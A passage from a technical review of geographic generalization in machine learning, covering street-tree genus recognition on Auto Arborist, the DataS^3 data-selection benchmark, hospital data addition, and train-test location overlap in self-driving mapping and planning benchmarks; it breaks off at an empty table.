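Recall for rare genera was zero in every city, including the 20 in the training pool. Most of these genera have fewer than ten examples, and some don't occur in the tests at all because each city's test zone is separate from its training zone. Holding out cities therefore can't show how well recognition of rare genera transfers to new cities, since the models didn't recognize them even in the training cities.

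Beery and colleagues tried changing the training loss so that it favours genera with few examples. They added a constant to the count of each genus to keep the correction from becoming extreme. With a constant of 1, a genus with 20,000 trees and one with 10 differ by a factor of about 1,800, and with a constant of 1,000 by a factor of about 21. These are the results for the western pool, averaged over the eight western cities:

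| Constant | All genera | Frequent | Common | Rare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 41.7% | 59.0% | 39.8% | 0.0% |
| 10 | 25.7% | 12.5% | 33.1% | 17.9% |
| 100 | 39.5% | 36.5% | 45.1% | 6.9% |
| 1,000 | 43.1% | 49.5% | 46.1% | 0.6% |

The model can learn to recognize some trees from rare genera, but few cities would accept the resulting drop in recall for frequent genera. With a constant of 10, average recall is 18% for rare genera and falls from 59% to 12.5% for frequent ones. A constant of 1,000 gives the highest overall average but barely changes recall for rare genera.

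### Faulty records

When the census is wrong about a tree, a correct prediction counts as an error. Volunteers misidentify some trees, cities differ on which plants count as trees rather than bushes, and a crew may have replaced a dead maple with an oak since the last census. Recorded positions are usually accurate to about three metres, but the error varies between cities. Trees in private gardens are also a problem because they appear in the photographs but not in the census.

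The best model's accuracy is 34.0% in Kitchener, compared with 72.2% in the neighbouring city of Cambridge, Ontario. Its recall there is only 21.3% even for frequent genera. Beery and colleagues don't explain the result, but shifted coordinates may be the cause, since many photographs would then show the tree next to the one in the record. Unfamiliarity with the city can't be the reason, because Kitchener is in the training pool.

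If Kitchener had been the eastern holdout city, its low score would have looked like a failure to generalize. With only one holdout city in each region, a single bad census could decide the result. Training on some of the city's own trees would help expose the problem, because a model can't learn much from labels that don't match the pictures.

### Later tests in unseen cities and forests

Auto Arborist starts from trees whose positions are already in a census. A city without a tree census must first find its trees, a step that Beery and colleagues left for later work. In *Where Are the City Trees?*, Firoze, Uppala and colleagues (2026) located individual trees from satellite images in 330 US cities. In 19 cities with reference data, they found 95% of the trees on average, and 92% of their detections were correct. Their method doesn't identify each tree's genus.

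As with animals in camera traps, finding trees seems to carry over to a new city more easily than naming their species. *WHU-STree* trained four methods to outline individual trees in Nanjing and tested them in Shenyang, which has a different climate. Three had a higher F1 in Shenyang, and the fourth's F1 fell only from 86.8% to 86.7%. Shenyang is probably the easier city, because its trees stand further apart and it has fewer shrubs to mistake for trees. Training one method to name species as well as outline trees barely changed the share of trees it found in Nanjing. In Shenyang, that share fell from 92.5% to 87.4%, although false alarms also fell by almost half. The data set has no species labels for Shenyang, so it can't be used to test naming across cities.

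Huynh, Gillespie and colleagues (2024) used the three holdout cities again to test genus identification in *Contrastive ground-level image and remote sensing pre-training improves representation learning*. They first trained networks to match street-level and aerial images of the same place, which requires no genus labels. They then fine-tuned each network on one small city and tested it in the holdout city of the same region: from Cupertino to Santa Monica, from Sioux Falls to Boulder, and from Charlottesville to Pittsburgh. They counted an answer as correct if the right genus was among the model's five best guesses, and averaged the results over genera.

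| Preparation of the street-level network | Santa Monica | Boulder | Pittsburgh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching street-level and aerial images | 22.1% | 17.9% | 15.0% |
| Comparing street-level images only | 14.0% | 14.2% | 12.8% |
| ImageNet | 16.3% | 12.2% | 12.7% |

Matching the two views helped in all three cities, but the scores with five guesses are still far below the 42% to 55% that the 2022 model reached with one guess after training on 20 labelled cities. The models differ in other ways too, but training on one small labelled city doesn't prepare a model well to recognize trees in another.

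*Continental-scale computer vision models reveal generalizable patterns and pitfalls* describes models that find and name trees of 100 genera in 23 North American cities. The models identified 67.1% of the street trees checked on the ground. They did better with more training data, particularly from the city being tested, so local labels remain valuable even in a large pool. The tests used separate parts of the training cities, so they don't show how the models would do in a city with no labels. Hulkund and colleagues also use Auto Arborist in their benchmark of ways to select training data for a specialized model.

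A larger data set doesn't necessarily fill this gap. *StreetTree* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) has 12 million street-level images of 8,363 species in 133 countries. It keeps all images of a tree on the same side of the split but doesn't hold out cities, so a test tree's neighbor on the same street can be in the training set. Its best model identifies the species correctly in 29% of test images, and could well do worse in an unseen city.

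Laser scans of trees provide stronger evidence that a random split can hide poor performance on new sources. Lee and Benes (2026), in *Three LiDARs, Twenty-Five Datasets*, studied a benchmark that pools scans of 33 species from 25 separately collected sources. Their model reached 85% accuracy on the official test, in which every source also appears in training. They then removed a species' scans from a group of sources, trained on the rest, which still included that species from other sources, and tested on the removed scans. On the same 5,566 trees, recall averaged over eight species fell from 82% with a random split to 36%, and accuracy fell from 95% to 60%. Because both tests used the same trees, harder test trees can't explain the drop.

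Lee and Benes also checked whether accuracy had fallen merely because the model had lost too many examples. In one part of the experiment, accuracy was 45% when they removed whole sources, but 94% when they removed the same number of trees of each species and scanner type at random. Accuracy for beech fell from 90% to 7% when 1,647 beech scans remained in training but none came from the same type of scanner as the test trees.

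In Lee and Benes's main test, other species from the tested source can remain in training, so the test differs slightly from holding out a site. A model could learn that scans from this source are never beech, which would make the test harder than one on a new source. When they removed a source completely, the drop shrank from 42 points to 37, so this effect seems real but small.

The drop was also smaller when all the data came from one survey programme. On PureForest, a collection of aerial laser scans from France, holding out whole forests lowered accuracy from 94% to 81%, and about 9 points of that loss remained after allowing for the smaller number of training examples. Similarly, nearly all of Auto Arborist's street-level images come from the same mapping service, so its holdout cities test a model on new streets and new mixes of trees, but hardly on a new kind of camera. The loss might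 be larger than in Pittsburgh if volunteers took a city's photos with their phones.

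## DataS^3: target cities inside and outside the training pool

A model for a city in Auto Arborist can be trained on that city's trees, its region's trees, or trees from nearly all the cities. It could also be trained on only the images in a large pool that best suit the city. DataS^3, a benchmark that Hulkund and colleagues introduced in April 2025, compares ways of choosing those images, and Auto Arborist is one of its five data sets. In DataS^3, a model trained on the whole pool was right on 35% of the test images from Surrey, British Columbia, while a model trained on a hand-picked 9% of the pool was right on 86%. Beery and colleagues, by contrast, had found that adding other cities' trees raised scores.

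### Choosing data for one deployment

Each deployment comes with a query set, a small sample of its images. Given a training pool T, the task is to find the subset S that produces the best model for that deployment:

S* = argmin over S ⊆ T of E[loss(f_S(x), y)]

Here f_S is the model trained on S, and E is the average over new images x and their labels y from the deployment. Finding S* by testing every subset is infeasible, because a pool of 781,000 images has 2^781,000 subsets and a model would have to be trained on each. Selection methods instead use the query set to estimate which images will help.

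After a method picks its subset, Hulkund and colleagues train a standard model on it and score the model on the deployment's test images. They use the same network, optimizer and loss function for every subset. Only the batch size and learning rate vary, and they choose these using a random tenth of the subset, not images from the target.

The query set has 1,500 images for each city in the tree data and about 300 for each camera-trap deployment. It contains at least two images of every class, so it also reveals rare genera that a random sample of that size would probably miss.

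In DataS^3, as in the other benchmarks, a held-out city contributes no images to the training pool, but it still supplies query images. A method that uses their labels has information about which genera grow in the city and roughly how common they are. In Auto Arborist's own tests, the model gets no information from the holdout cities. DataS^3 measures how well a model could do in a city if someone labelled 1,500 images there and used them only to select training data from other cities.

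| Method | Information about the target | What it keeps from the pool |
|---|---|---|
| Image-Align | Unlabelled query images | Images whose embeddings are close to those of at least 1, 10 or 100 query images |
| Near-Nbors | Unlabelled query images | The clusters of images, out of 1,000, that lie nearest to the query images |
| Match-Label | Which classes occur | All images of those classes |
| Match-Dist | How common each class is | 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the pool, sampled to match the class shares |
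| CLIP-score | None, as described | The images that best fit their own captions, as judged by CLIP |
| Hand-chosen | Location and expert knowledge | Images from the same place or the nearest ones |

Hulkund and colleagues group CLIP-score with the methods that use query labels. But they describe it as comparing each pool image with a caption such as "a camera trap image of a lion", which favours clear images over ones that resemble the target.

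DataS^3 reports the best version of each method. If that version was chosen by its test score, the scores of methods with several versions are somewhat too high, because those methods had several chances to do well.

### Two accounts of which cities are held out

The four target cities are Surrey, Calgary, Los Angeles and Washington. Two are in the training pool, along with 19 other cities, and two are held out, but the paper by Hulkund and colleagues is inconsistent about which. In the main text, Surrey and Calgary are in the pool and Los Angeles and Washington are held out. In the appendix, it is the other way round.

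The hand-chosen subsets are fairly strong evidence that Los Angeles and Washington are held out. For a city in the pool, the experts used the city's own images, and for a held-out city they used images from the nearest cities. The main text and appendix both list San Francisco and San Jose as the sources for Los Angeles, and Charlottesville, Pittsburgh and New York as the sources for Washington. The scores also fit, since the hand-chosen subsets gave 86% accuracy in Surrey and Calgary but less than 40% in Los Angeles and Washington.

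The appendix has other errors. It lists 15, 30 and 33 classes for Calgary, Los Angeles and Washington, but 30, 175 and 67 genera. The wrong numbers are those of three camera-trap deployments, so someone probably copied the table and didn't update it. Neither the benchmark's project page nor the ICML 2025 listing for *DataS3* names the held-out cities.

### The street-tree results

These are accuracies for a ResNet-50 network, trained on 781,000 images in the case of the whole pool.

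| City | In the pool? | Whole pool | Hand-chosen | Match-Label | Match-Dist | Image-Align |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surrey | Yes | 35% | 86% | 67% | 74% | 38% |
| Calgary | Yes | 48% | 86% | 65% | 56% | 11% |
| Los Angeles | No | 16% | 38% | 16% | 23% | 16% |
| Washington | No | 14% | 39% | 10% | 23% | 10% |

In Los Angeles and Washington, the hand-chosen subsets more than doubled accuracy without any local training images. The subsets were also small, with 35,000 images for Los Angeles and 26,000 for Washington. New York, one of Washington's three source cities, has 560,069 trees in Auto Arborist, so Washington's subset can't include every tree from those cities. This may be partly because the public release has images for only a million trees.

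The two methods that need no labels did badly. Their largest gain over training on the whole pool was 4 points, by Near-Nbors in Surrey. In Calgary, both reduced accuracy from 48% to 14% or less.

With hand-chosen subsets, accuracy was about 47 points higher in the two pool cities than in the two held-out ones. Part of this gap could be because Los Angeles, with 175 genera, is harder than Calgary, with 30. In the 2022 results, the best model by Beery and colleagues, which had training trees from all four cities, averaged 86% accuracy in Surrey and Calgary and 77% in Los Angeles and Washington. If the difference in difficulty is similar in DataS^3, it accounts for about 9 of the 47 points, and most of the rest comes from the lack of local images or the smaller size of the subsets.

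### Did the other cities' trees cause the harm?

Hulkund and colleagues conclude that irrelevant data from the pool are "actively harmful" to a specialized model. This seems to conflict with the results from Auto Arborist, where class-averaged recall rose by an average of 21 points when training expanded from one city to the full pool.

The two studies use different scores, so pooling could help by one measure and hurt by the other. Trees from other cities add examples of locally rare genera, which should raise class-averaged recall, but they may reduce accuracy on common genera. However, the best full-pool model from Beery and colleagues reached 82% accuracy in Surrey and 89% in Calgary, 47 and 41 points higher than the whole-pool model in DataS^3. The 2022 model combined several images of each tree, but this raised class-averaged recall by only 3 to 5 points over a single street-level image.

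So a model trained on many cities can be about as accurate in Surrey and Calgary as the local models in DataS^3. The main question is why the DataS^3 model trained on the whole pool did so badly.

#### Training and images

Differences in training may be part of the explanation. Beery and colleagues trained a larger network, ResNet-101, for six passes through the data, on street-level images of 1,152 by 768 pixels with random flips and crops. Hulkund and colleagues used ResNet-50 and didn't alter the images during training. Weak training might hurt a model trained on 21 cities more than a model trained on one, because it has more genera and more kinds of street to learn, but this is a conjecture. The choice of network isn't the whole explanation. When Hulkund and colleagues instead adapted a vision transformer by training a small number of added weights, accuracy in Surrey was still only 45%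 with the whole pool, compared with 89% for the hand-chosen subset.

The type of image is uncertain too. The appendix describes the task as recognizing trees in aerial images, which were far less informative than street-level ones in the 2022 study. Aerial images would explain the low scores for the whole pool, but they would also make the 86% with local data surprisingly high.

The smaller public set of images is a less likely cause, because Beery and colleagues report checking that its results are consistent with those from the full data set.

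#### Class lists

The whole-pool model may label one of Surrey's trees a jacaranda, a genus that Surrey lacks. A model trained only on Surrey's trees can't make this kind of error. Match-Label tests how much this matters by removing all genera that don't occur in the target city. Accuracy rose by 32 points in Surrey and 17 in Calgary, but didn't change in Los Angeles, where most genera in the pool probably occur.

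When a city's genera are known, a model can get this benefit without discarding any images if it is trained on the whole pool and its answers are then restricted to those genera. None of the methods in the benchmark does this, so the gain from Match-Label may come from the shorter list of answers rather than from removing harmful images.

The subset sizes are also puzzling. Surrey has 24 of Calgary's 30 genera, including maple, elm, ash and spruce, plus 42 that Calgary lacks. Its Match-Label subset should almost certainly be larger than Calgary's, but it has 368,000 images to Calgary's 532,000.

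#### The mix of genera

Match-Dist raised accuracy in Surrey from 35% to 74% with a training set 90% as large as the pool. If no image appears twice in this set, the method removed only a tenth of the pool, which can change the L1 distance between the pool's mix of genera and Surrey's by at most 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 2. A gain of 39 points from such a small change would suggest that the model trained on the whole pool had failed for a reason other than irrelevant trees, such as a poor training run.

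If the method instead drew some images repeatedly, it could match Surrey's mix closely. The gain would then be evidence that the model had learned the wrong expectations about how common each genus is. A model can correct such expectations after training. If only the class shares differ between the pool and the city, then

P_city(y | x) ∝ P_pool(y | x) · P_city(y) / P_pool(y)

Suppose a blurred photograph fits a spruce twice as well as a pine, but the training pool has ten pines for every spruce. A model trained on that pool will give odds of 5 to 1 for pine. In a city with five spruces for every pine, the correct odds are 10 to 1 for spruce. Multiplying the model's spruce-to-pine odds by 50, which is the city's spruce-to-pine ratio divided by the pool's, gives the correct odds without removing any pines from the training set.

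This correction uses the same information as Match-Dist. If it brought the whole-pool model close to 86% in Surrey, the other cities' images would be harmless. If it didn't, a difference in appearance or a fault in training would be more likely.

### Camera traps in a forest and a savanna

DataS^3 also has four camera-trap deployments, made by grouping cameras from the WILDS test sets by location. Deployments 1 and 3 use cameras that are also in the training pool, and deployments 2 and 4 use held-out cameras.

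The main text names regions for these deployments that don't match the species in the appendix. Deployments 1 and 2 both have chimpanzees, L'Hoest's monkeys and black-fronted duikers, which suggests mountain forest in central Africa. Deployments 3 and 4 both have Grevy's zebras and Guenther's dik-diks, which live in the dry savannas of East Africa. Each habitat therefore seems to have one deployment with known cameras and one with new cameras.

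| Deployment | Cameras | Query set only | Whole pool | Hand-chosen | Match-Dist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, forest | Known | 70% | 66% | 65% | 74% |
| 2, forest | New | 78% | 34% | 35% | 49% |
| 3, savanna | Known | 44% | 72% | 75% | 75% |
| 4, savanna | New | 46% | 66% | 67% | 74% |

With the whole training pool, accuracy in the forest was 32 points lower at new cameras than at known ones, but in the savanna it was only 6 points lower. Accuracy at the new savanna cameras was as high as at the known forest cameras. The forest comparison is not quite fair, because the class list for deployment 2 has a class for empty images and the list for deployment 1 doesn't. The model may have lost points by mistaking moving leaves for animals.

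For the new cameras, the experts chose pool images from within 500 kilometres and removed species that don't occur in the test set. A real project could only guess at that list of species. Even with this advantage, the hand-chosen subsets changed accuracy by only −1 to +3 points. Hulkund and colleagues report gains of up to 11.9 points on these data, but their ResNet-50 results table shows no gain that large for the hand-chosen subsets.

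DataS^3 suggests that Thomson's gazelles explain the pattern. The training pool has many of them, and according to the paper they occur only in deployment 2, so the other three deployments should benefit more from a selected subset. But the appendix lists no gazelles for any of the four deployments, and deployments 1 and 4 gained no more than deployment 2.

These results are much weaker evidence of harm than the tree results. The hand-chosen subsets contain 7% to 16% of the pool, so the rest seems to have been nearly useless to these deployments rather than damaging. A team could still save a lot of computing time by leaving it out.

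Local labels had a larger effect. In deployment 2, a model trained on 302 query images was right 78% of the time, compared with 34% for one trained on 130,000 images from other cameras. The query images come from the same cameras as the test images, so the model may have learned some of the backgrounds. But a project that labels images from its own cameras has the same advantage as long as the cameras don't move. In the savanna deployments, which have at least twice as many classes, training on a few hundred query images didn't beat training on the pool. The selection methods never add the query images to their subsets, although that would be the obvious thing to do in practice.

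### Driving, fish and household objects

The other three data sets do not follow a single pattern. In the driving data set, the model predicts the steering angle from a camera image taken in Boston's Seaport or in one of three districts of Singapore. The pool includes images from all four places, and the hand-chosen subset for each place consists of the images from that place.

| Place | Mean squared error, whole pool | Mean squared error, own images |
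|---|---|---|
| Boston Seaport | 0.050 | 0.029 |
| Holland Village, Singapore | 0.021 | 0.049 |
| One-North, Singapore | 0.068 | 0.038 |
| Queenstown, Singapore | 0.048 | 0.039 |

Training on the local subset reduced the error in three places but more than doubled it in Holland Village, which has the fewest local images. Hulkund and colleagues write that other subsets beat the whole pool there, but none does in their table. The images are frames from continuous video, and the paper's main text describes a random split within each place, so the training data likely contain near-copies of test frames. This leakage would favour the local subset, because near-copies make up a larger share of it than of the pool.

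Training on underwater video from the same region as the test video improved average precision in detecting fish by 1 to 13 points out of 100 across four regions. Training on photographs from the same country raised accuracy in naming everyday objects by 3 points for Nigeria and 2 points for Indonesia.

#### When the network's features stay fixed

In another experiment, Hulkund and colleagues kept a pretrained vision transformer fixed and trained only a linear classifier on its features (a linear probe). The advantage of the hand-chosen tree subsets shrank to between 5 and 20 points. On the camera traps, training on the whole pool was better in all four deployments, by 6 to 16 points. Hulkund and colleagues suggest that the choice of data matters less with a linear probe because it can't change the features.

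DataS^3 also tested random subsets and three selection methods at several subset sizes, using linear probes. In 9 of 16 deployments, no subset beat the whole pool, which is hard to reconcile with a general rule that irrelevant training data hurt performance.

In every camera-trap deployment, a linear probe trained on the query set of about 300 local images beat one trained on the whole pool by 17 to 35 points. With good fixed features, a small sample from the right cameras was more useful than 130,000 images from elsewhere.

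Some of the linear-probe figures are probably wrong. A classifier trained on 500 Nigerian query images reached 85% accuracy on everyday objects, but one trained on 2,900 other Nigerian images reached only 8%. The driving errors for the whole pool and for Near-Nbors are also identical or almost identical to the camera-trap accuracies in the same columns. The tree and camera-trap results have no such obvious faults, but they come from the same table.

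### When one more hospital helps or hurts

A fairer test of whether added data do harm would keep the amount of data equal. Shen, Raji and Chen did this in *The Data Addition Dilemma* (2024), using records from 12 intensive-care units in the United States. Each hospital contributed 1,500 patients for training and 400 for testing, and the model predicted which patients would die. The score is the AUC, the chance that a patient who died received a higher risk score than one who survived. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1.

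The effect depended on the pair of hospitals. With logistic regression, a simple linear model, adding patients from hospital 443 raised the AUC at hospital 243 by 0.08 but lowered it at hospital 420 by 0.01. Both training sets doubled in size, so the amount of data can't explain the difference. At hospital 73, replacing the training data with another hospital's worked better than adding to it. A model trained only on hospital 199 had an AUC 0.06 higher than one trained on hospital 73's own patients. Only 1.9% of patients at hospital 73 died, so its training set included fewer than 30 deaths.

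Shen and colleagues explain how a larger training set can become less suitable. Suppose the pool combines n_1 examples from a source at distance δ_1 from the target with n_2 examples from a source at distance δ_2. If distances simply averaged, the pool's distance would be

δ = (n_1 · δ_1 + n_2 · δ_2) / (n_1 + n_2)

With 2,000 examples at distance 0.1 and 8,000 at distance 0.5, the average is 0.42, over four times the distance of the small source alone. For the family of distances they use, the true value can be lower than this average. A greater distance raises a theoretical upper limit on the error but doesn't necessarily raise the error itself, because the model may still learn something useful from the extra examples.

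To decide which hospitals to add, they trained a classifier to tell the patients of two hospitals apart. If it can't, the hospitals are similar. They then added the three most similar or the three least similar hospitals to the data from hospital 199.

| Training data for hospital 199 | AUC |
|---|---|
| Its own patients | 0.842 |
| With the three most similar hospitals | 0.855 |
| With the three least similar hospitals | 0.826 |
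| With a mixture of all the hospitals | 0.842 |

The differences are small for a test of 400 patients, of whom typically 20 to 40 died. The similarity measure also explains only about 9% of the variation in how AUC changes when a model moves between hospitals (correlation −0.30). Comparing the hospitals by their patients' age, race and sex did worse, showing no significant correlation with the change.

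The type of model also mattered. An LSTM, a neural network for sequences, improved slightly at hospital 443 even when Shen and colleagues added data from the three least similar hospitals. A flexible model can learn separate patterns for different hospitals, while a linear model has to fit a single compromise to all of them. By this reasoning, data from distant cities should do fairly little harm to a deep network trained on street trees, which is another reason to suspect a problem with how the whole-pool model in DataS^3 was trained.

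### Selecting by usefulness instead of resemblance

Image-Align chooses pictures that look like the query images, but these may not be the ones that would most improve the model. A thousand near-identical pictures of maples from one street may all resemble a query image, but training on all of them may help little more than training on a few. Engstrom, Feldmann and Mądry (2024) similarly found that training language models on text selected for its resemblance to high-quality sources sometimes gave worse results than training on randomly selected text.

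*TSDS*, a method for fine-tuning language models, therefore selects varied data that match the target and reduces the influence of near-duplicates. In one set of experiments, training on 1% of the data, selected this way, often beat training on the full data set. So DataS^3 is not the only work to find that a small subset can outperform the whole pool, though language models and tree classifiers may respond to extra data quite differently.

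Another approach looks at how each example would change the model. The gradient of an example is the direction in which training on it would push the model's weights. Killamsetty, Sivasubramanian and colleagues (2021), in *GRAD-MATCH*, choose a subset S and weights w_i so that the combined push is close to that of a reference set:

minimize over S and w: ‖ Σ_{i in S} w_i · g_i − g_ref ‖

Here g_i is the gradient of example i, and g_ref is the gradient of the full training set or of a validation set. The algorithm repeatedly adds the examples that most reduce the remaining mismatch and adjusts the weights. A second photograph of the same maple adds little because the first already contributes a similar gradient. If the reference is the full pool, however, the subset will match the pool, which doesn't help with a city that differs from it.

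*Exploration into gradient-based coreset methods for targeted subset selection* (Zhu, Hulkund and Beery, 2026) adapted this idea to DataS^3. Its method, Grad-Match-ACF, selects images from each class in proportion to the class's frequency in the deployment. If 30% of a city's trees are spruces and the method can keep 10,000 images, about 3,000 should be of spruces. The method did best in most DataS^3 deployments and was up to 18 times faster than the leading gradient-matching methods.

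This fits the earlier results, in which Match-Dist was often the best automatic method for trees and camera traps. It also means that Grad-Match-ACF needs the deployment's class frequencies, so a city would have to label a sample of its trees or find a reliable estimate. Zhu and colleagues compared Grad-Match-ACF with traditional methods for choosing small training sets. Outperforming those methods doesn't establish that it would beat a model trained well on all the cities and corrected for the local mix of trees.

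## Self-driving datasets: shared streets and unseen cities

Cars that collect driving data often travel the same streets many times, so splitting the data by drive can still put the same street in both the training and test sets. Keeping each drive in a single set avoids the near-copies that probably affect the steering data in DataS^3, but a later drive along the same street still shows the same kerbs, lane markings and buildings.

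Lilja, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Localization Is All You Evaluate*, measured this overlap in two widely used data sets. nuScenes has 1,000 short drives in Boston and Singapore, covering only about 5 square kilometres. Argoverse 2 has 1,000 drives in six US cities, covering 17 square kilometres. In the standard nuScenes split, 79.4% of the validation samples and 85.5% of the test samples lie within 5 metres of a training sample. For Argoverse 2, the figures are 45.0% and 41.9%.

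### Drawing a map from memory

The overlap matters most for online mapping, in which a model draws a map of the road around the car from its current camera images, sometimes with laser scans. The map usually covers 60 by 30 metres and shows lane dividers, road boundaries and pedestrian crossings. Online mapping is meant to let a car drive where nobody has made a detailed map, but a model that recognizes a building from training can reproduce the map of that spot without inferring the road layout from the images.

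In an example from Lilja and colleagues, MapTR, one of these models, drew lane markings hidden behind trucks and a side road that no camera could see. MapTR uses only the current images, so it had probably learned the layout of that street from training drives.

The usual score is mean average precision (mAP). A predicted line counts as correct if its Chamfer distance from a true line is below a threshold. This is the average distance from points on each line to the nearest point on the other. Average precision (AP) then works as it did for boxes around animals. The mAP is the mean over three thresholds, in metres, and over the classes of line:

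mAP = mean over classes of (AP_0.5 + AP_1.0 + AP_1.5) / 3

To remove the overlap, Lilja and colleagues drew regions on the map by hand and assigned each region to training (70%), validation (15%) or testing (15%). Every city contributes to all three sets, and they kept the mix of residential, commercial and industrial areas similar. This left about 1% of the nuScenes validation and test samples within 5 metres of a training sample, and none in Argoverse 2. They then trained each model again on the new split. These are the test scores for models that use only cameras:

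| Model | nuScenes, standard | nuScenes, disjoint | Argoverse 2, standard | Argoverse 2, disjoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VectorMapNet | 54.8 | 18.2 | 42.0 | 32.9 |
| MapTR | 59.9 | 19.7 | 62.1 | 48.2 |
| MapTRv2 | 72.7 | 26.2 | 65.3 | 55.2 |
| StreamMapNet | 74.4 | 27.9 | 60.8 | 52.6 |

MapTRv2 and StreamMapNet each lost 46.5 points on nuScenes. The drops on Argoverse 2 were only 8 to 14 points, probably because its standard split has less overlap and its training drives cover more streets.

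The two splits have different test streets, so harder streets could account for some of the drop, but another experiment points to memorization. Lilja and colleagues trained MapTRv2 on four times as many frames from the same nuScenes drives, with about the same number of training steps. Its validation mAP rose from 61.5 to 86.4 on the standard split, where training and validation share streets, but only from 26.7 to 27.2 on the disjoint one.

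*AerialFusionMapNet* (2026), which adds aerial images to those from the car's cameras, reports a similar contrast within the standard split. Its mAP is 84.4 overall but 54.0 on the few validation samples outside the training area, close to its 54.7 on a disjoint split. High scores on the standard split are still common. *ReSMap* (2026), which uses satellite images, reaches 84.9 on it, but also reports results on a disjoint split and warns that the standard split may overestimate generalization.

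The remaining overlap depends on the radius used to measure it. *Uncertainty-Instructed Structure Injection for Generalizable HD Map Construction* (2025) counts training locations within 30 metres of a test location, roughly as far as these maps extend ahead of the car, and finds that a region-based split of nuScenes still has an overlap of 11%. This may do little harm, since Lilja and colleagues found that removing samples near the borders of their own regions had a negligible effect.

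### Design choices that no longer helped

The ranking of the models stayed largely the same, but some conclusions about how to build them changed, including one about lifting, the step that turns camera image features into a view from above. On the standard nuScenes split, MapTR scored 48.8 with the lifting method GKT and 47.8 with BEVFormer. On the disjoint split, it scored higher with BEVFormer (20.6) than with GKT (19.0). Lilja and colleagues consider the differences too small to call any lifting method the best.

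They also repeated tests of extra training tasks for MapTRv2. Teaching it to estimate depth had raised mAP by 3.2 points on the standard nuScenes split, but it added 0.6 points on the disjoint split and nothing on Argoverse 2. All the extra tasks together added 4.9 points on the standard nuScenes split, 1.4 on the disjoint one and 4.3 on Argoverse 2. The tasks are therefore useful, but the nuScenes results were misleading about which ones help.

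### From unseen streets to unseen cities

Lilja and colleagues also built splits that hold out larger areas. For Argoverse 2, they held out Miami, then Pittsburgh, then the four other cities together. For nuScenes, they held out one or two of the three Singapore districts, with Boston and the rest of Singapore in the training pool. These are the validation scores for MapTRv2, averaged over the different choices of held-out area in the last row:

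| Split | nuScenes | Argoverse 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, with shared streets | 61.5 | 67.7 |
| Other streets in the same cities | 26.7 | 53.1 |
| Held-out cities (nuScenes: held-out districts) | 21.4 | 45.5 |

Most of the drop occurs between the first two rows, where the training data no longer includes the test streets but still includes other streets in the same city. Someone who compared only the standard split with a held-out city would attribute the whole drop to the new city, even though testing on unseen streets in the same city would cause most of it.

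The number of training cities may also matter. MapTRv2 scored 40.5 in the other four cities when it trained on only Miami and Pittsburgh. When it trained on five cities, it scored 48.8 in Pittsburgh and 47.2 in Miami. The other three models also did worst with two training cities, although that training set had slightly more images. However, the four smaller cities may be harder to map, so this is only weak evidence that variety helped.

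### Planners that know the road

A map usually matters only as an aid to driving, and a car might drive well with a poor one. End-to-end driving models plan a path directly from sensor data. A common test is NAVSIMv1, which uses recorded scenes from Boston, Pittsburgh, Las Vegas and Singapore. The model plans four seconds of driving while the other vehicles repeat their recorded movements. The test score rises with progress, comfort and a safe time margin before any collision, and it falls to zero if the plan leaves the road.

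In *Don't Test Where You Trained*, Poh, Rösch and Stiller (2026) found that 89.6% of the test scenes in the standard split lie within 4 metres of a training scene. They made a disjoint split with all four cities in every set and trained one version of each planner on each split. They scored each version on its own test set, and also scored both on the same 7,941 scenes. Neither version had trained on those scenes, but the one trained on the standard split had often trained on other drives through the same places.

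| Planner | Change with disjoint training, own test sets | Change with disjoint training, same scenes |
|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | −2.1 | −6.1 |
| Latent TransFuser | −0.3 | −3.8 |
| DrivoR | −1.4 | −3.4 |
| Ego-MLP, without sensors | +2.3 | −1.5 |

With separate test sets, differences in their difficulty hid most of the loss. Ego-MLP uses only the car's own motion, so it cannot recognize a place. Its loss of 1.5 points is therefore a rough estimate of how much loss comes from other differences between the training sets.

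The losses were concentrated on streets that the standard training set covered. Where a training drive had passed within 5 metres in the same direction, DiffusionDrive lost 6.9 points and DrivoR lost 4.0, compared with 0.7 and 0.3 elsewhere. Planners can apparently memorize places without map labels, since DrivoR shows this gap although it never learns to draw a map, and removing the mapping task from the other two planners did not close their gaps.

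Poh and colleagues also trained SparseDrive, which detects objects, draws a map and plans, on the disjoint nuScenes split of Lilja and colleagues. Its mapping mAP fell from 55.1 to 22.3, its object detection mAP fell from 41.8 to 32.8, and its average collision rate rose from 0.08% to 0.79%. *MapLightning* (2026) keeps the standard split for object detection because overlap matters less for moving objects than for fixed parts of the road. SparseDrive's smaller drop in detection fits that reasoning, but a drop of 9 points suggests that detection is still affected.

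#### Two studies that removed Pittsburgh

Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026), in *Driving on Memory*, reached a different conclusion about memorization. They first showed how much knowing a place helps on NAVSIMv1. DrivoR scored 93.7 with its cameras and 72.9 without them. When they replaced the current images with stored features from training drives at the same location, it scored 91.1. It nearly matched its camera score by knowing the road and the car's initial motion, although it could not see the traffic.

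A model could get its knowledge of a road by observing it during the test or by remembering it from training. To distinguish between these, Löwens and colleagues removed Pittsburgh from DrivoR's training pool and tested it there on NAVSIMv2, a later version of the benchmark. Its score rose from 39.0 to 42.7. In Bench2Drive, a simulated benchmark, removing two towns from training barely changed the driving score in those towns, from 61.0 to 61.2. The researchers conclude that memorized locations are probably not the main explanation for DrivoR's performance.

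When Poh and colleagues repeated the Pittsburgh test with recorded NAVSIMv1 scenes, DiffusionDrive and Latent TransFuser each lost about 11 points there and less than one point in the other cities. Ego-MLP lost 3.3 points in Pittsburgh. The choice of planner probably doesn't fully explain the disagreement, because in the comparison of the two splits DrivoR lost 9.1 points at Pittsburgh locations that the standard training drives had passed. The disagreement may also arise because NAVSIMv2 adds artificially rendered views from positions off the recorded path, where remembering a street may help less, but nobody has yet tested this directly.

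The 11 points also don't measure how unfamiliar Pittsburgh is to a model trained on the other cities. On the disjoint split, DiffusionDrive lost 16.1 points and Latent TransFuser lost 7.7 at Pittsburgh locations they would otherwise have seen in training, even though the training pool included other Pittsburgh streets. The scenes differ, but for these two planners the loss seems to come mostly from not training on those particular streets.

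### Training in one city

*CityGen* (Qian, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduced CityTransfer-Bench, in which models train on nuScenes data from Singapore and are tested on data from Boston. It uses a different model for each of three tasks: detecting objects in 3D, labelling the road area in a view from above, and planning. The comparison model trains on both cities.

| Score | Both cities | Singapore only | Singapore with CityGen |
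|---|---|---|---|
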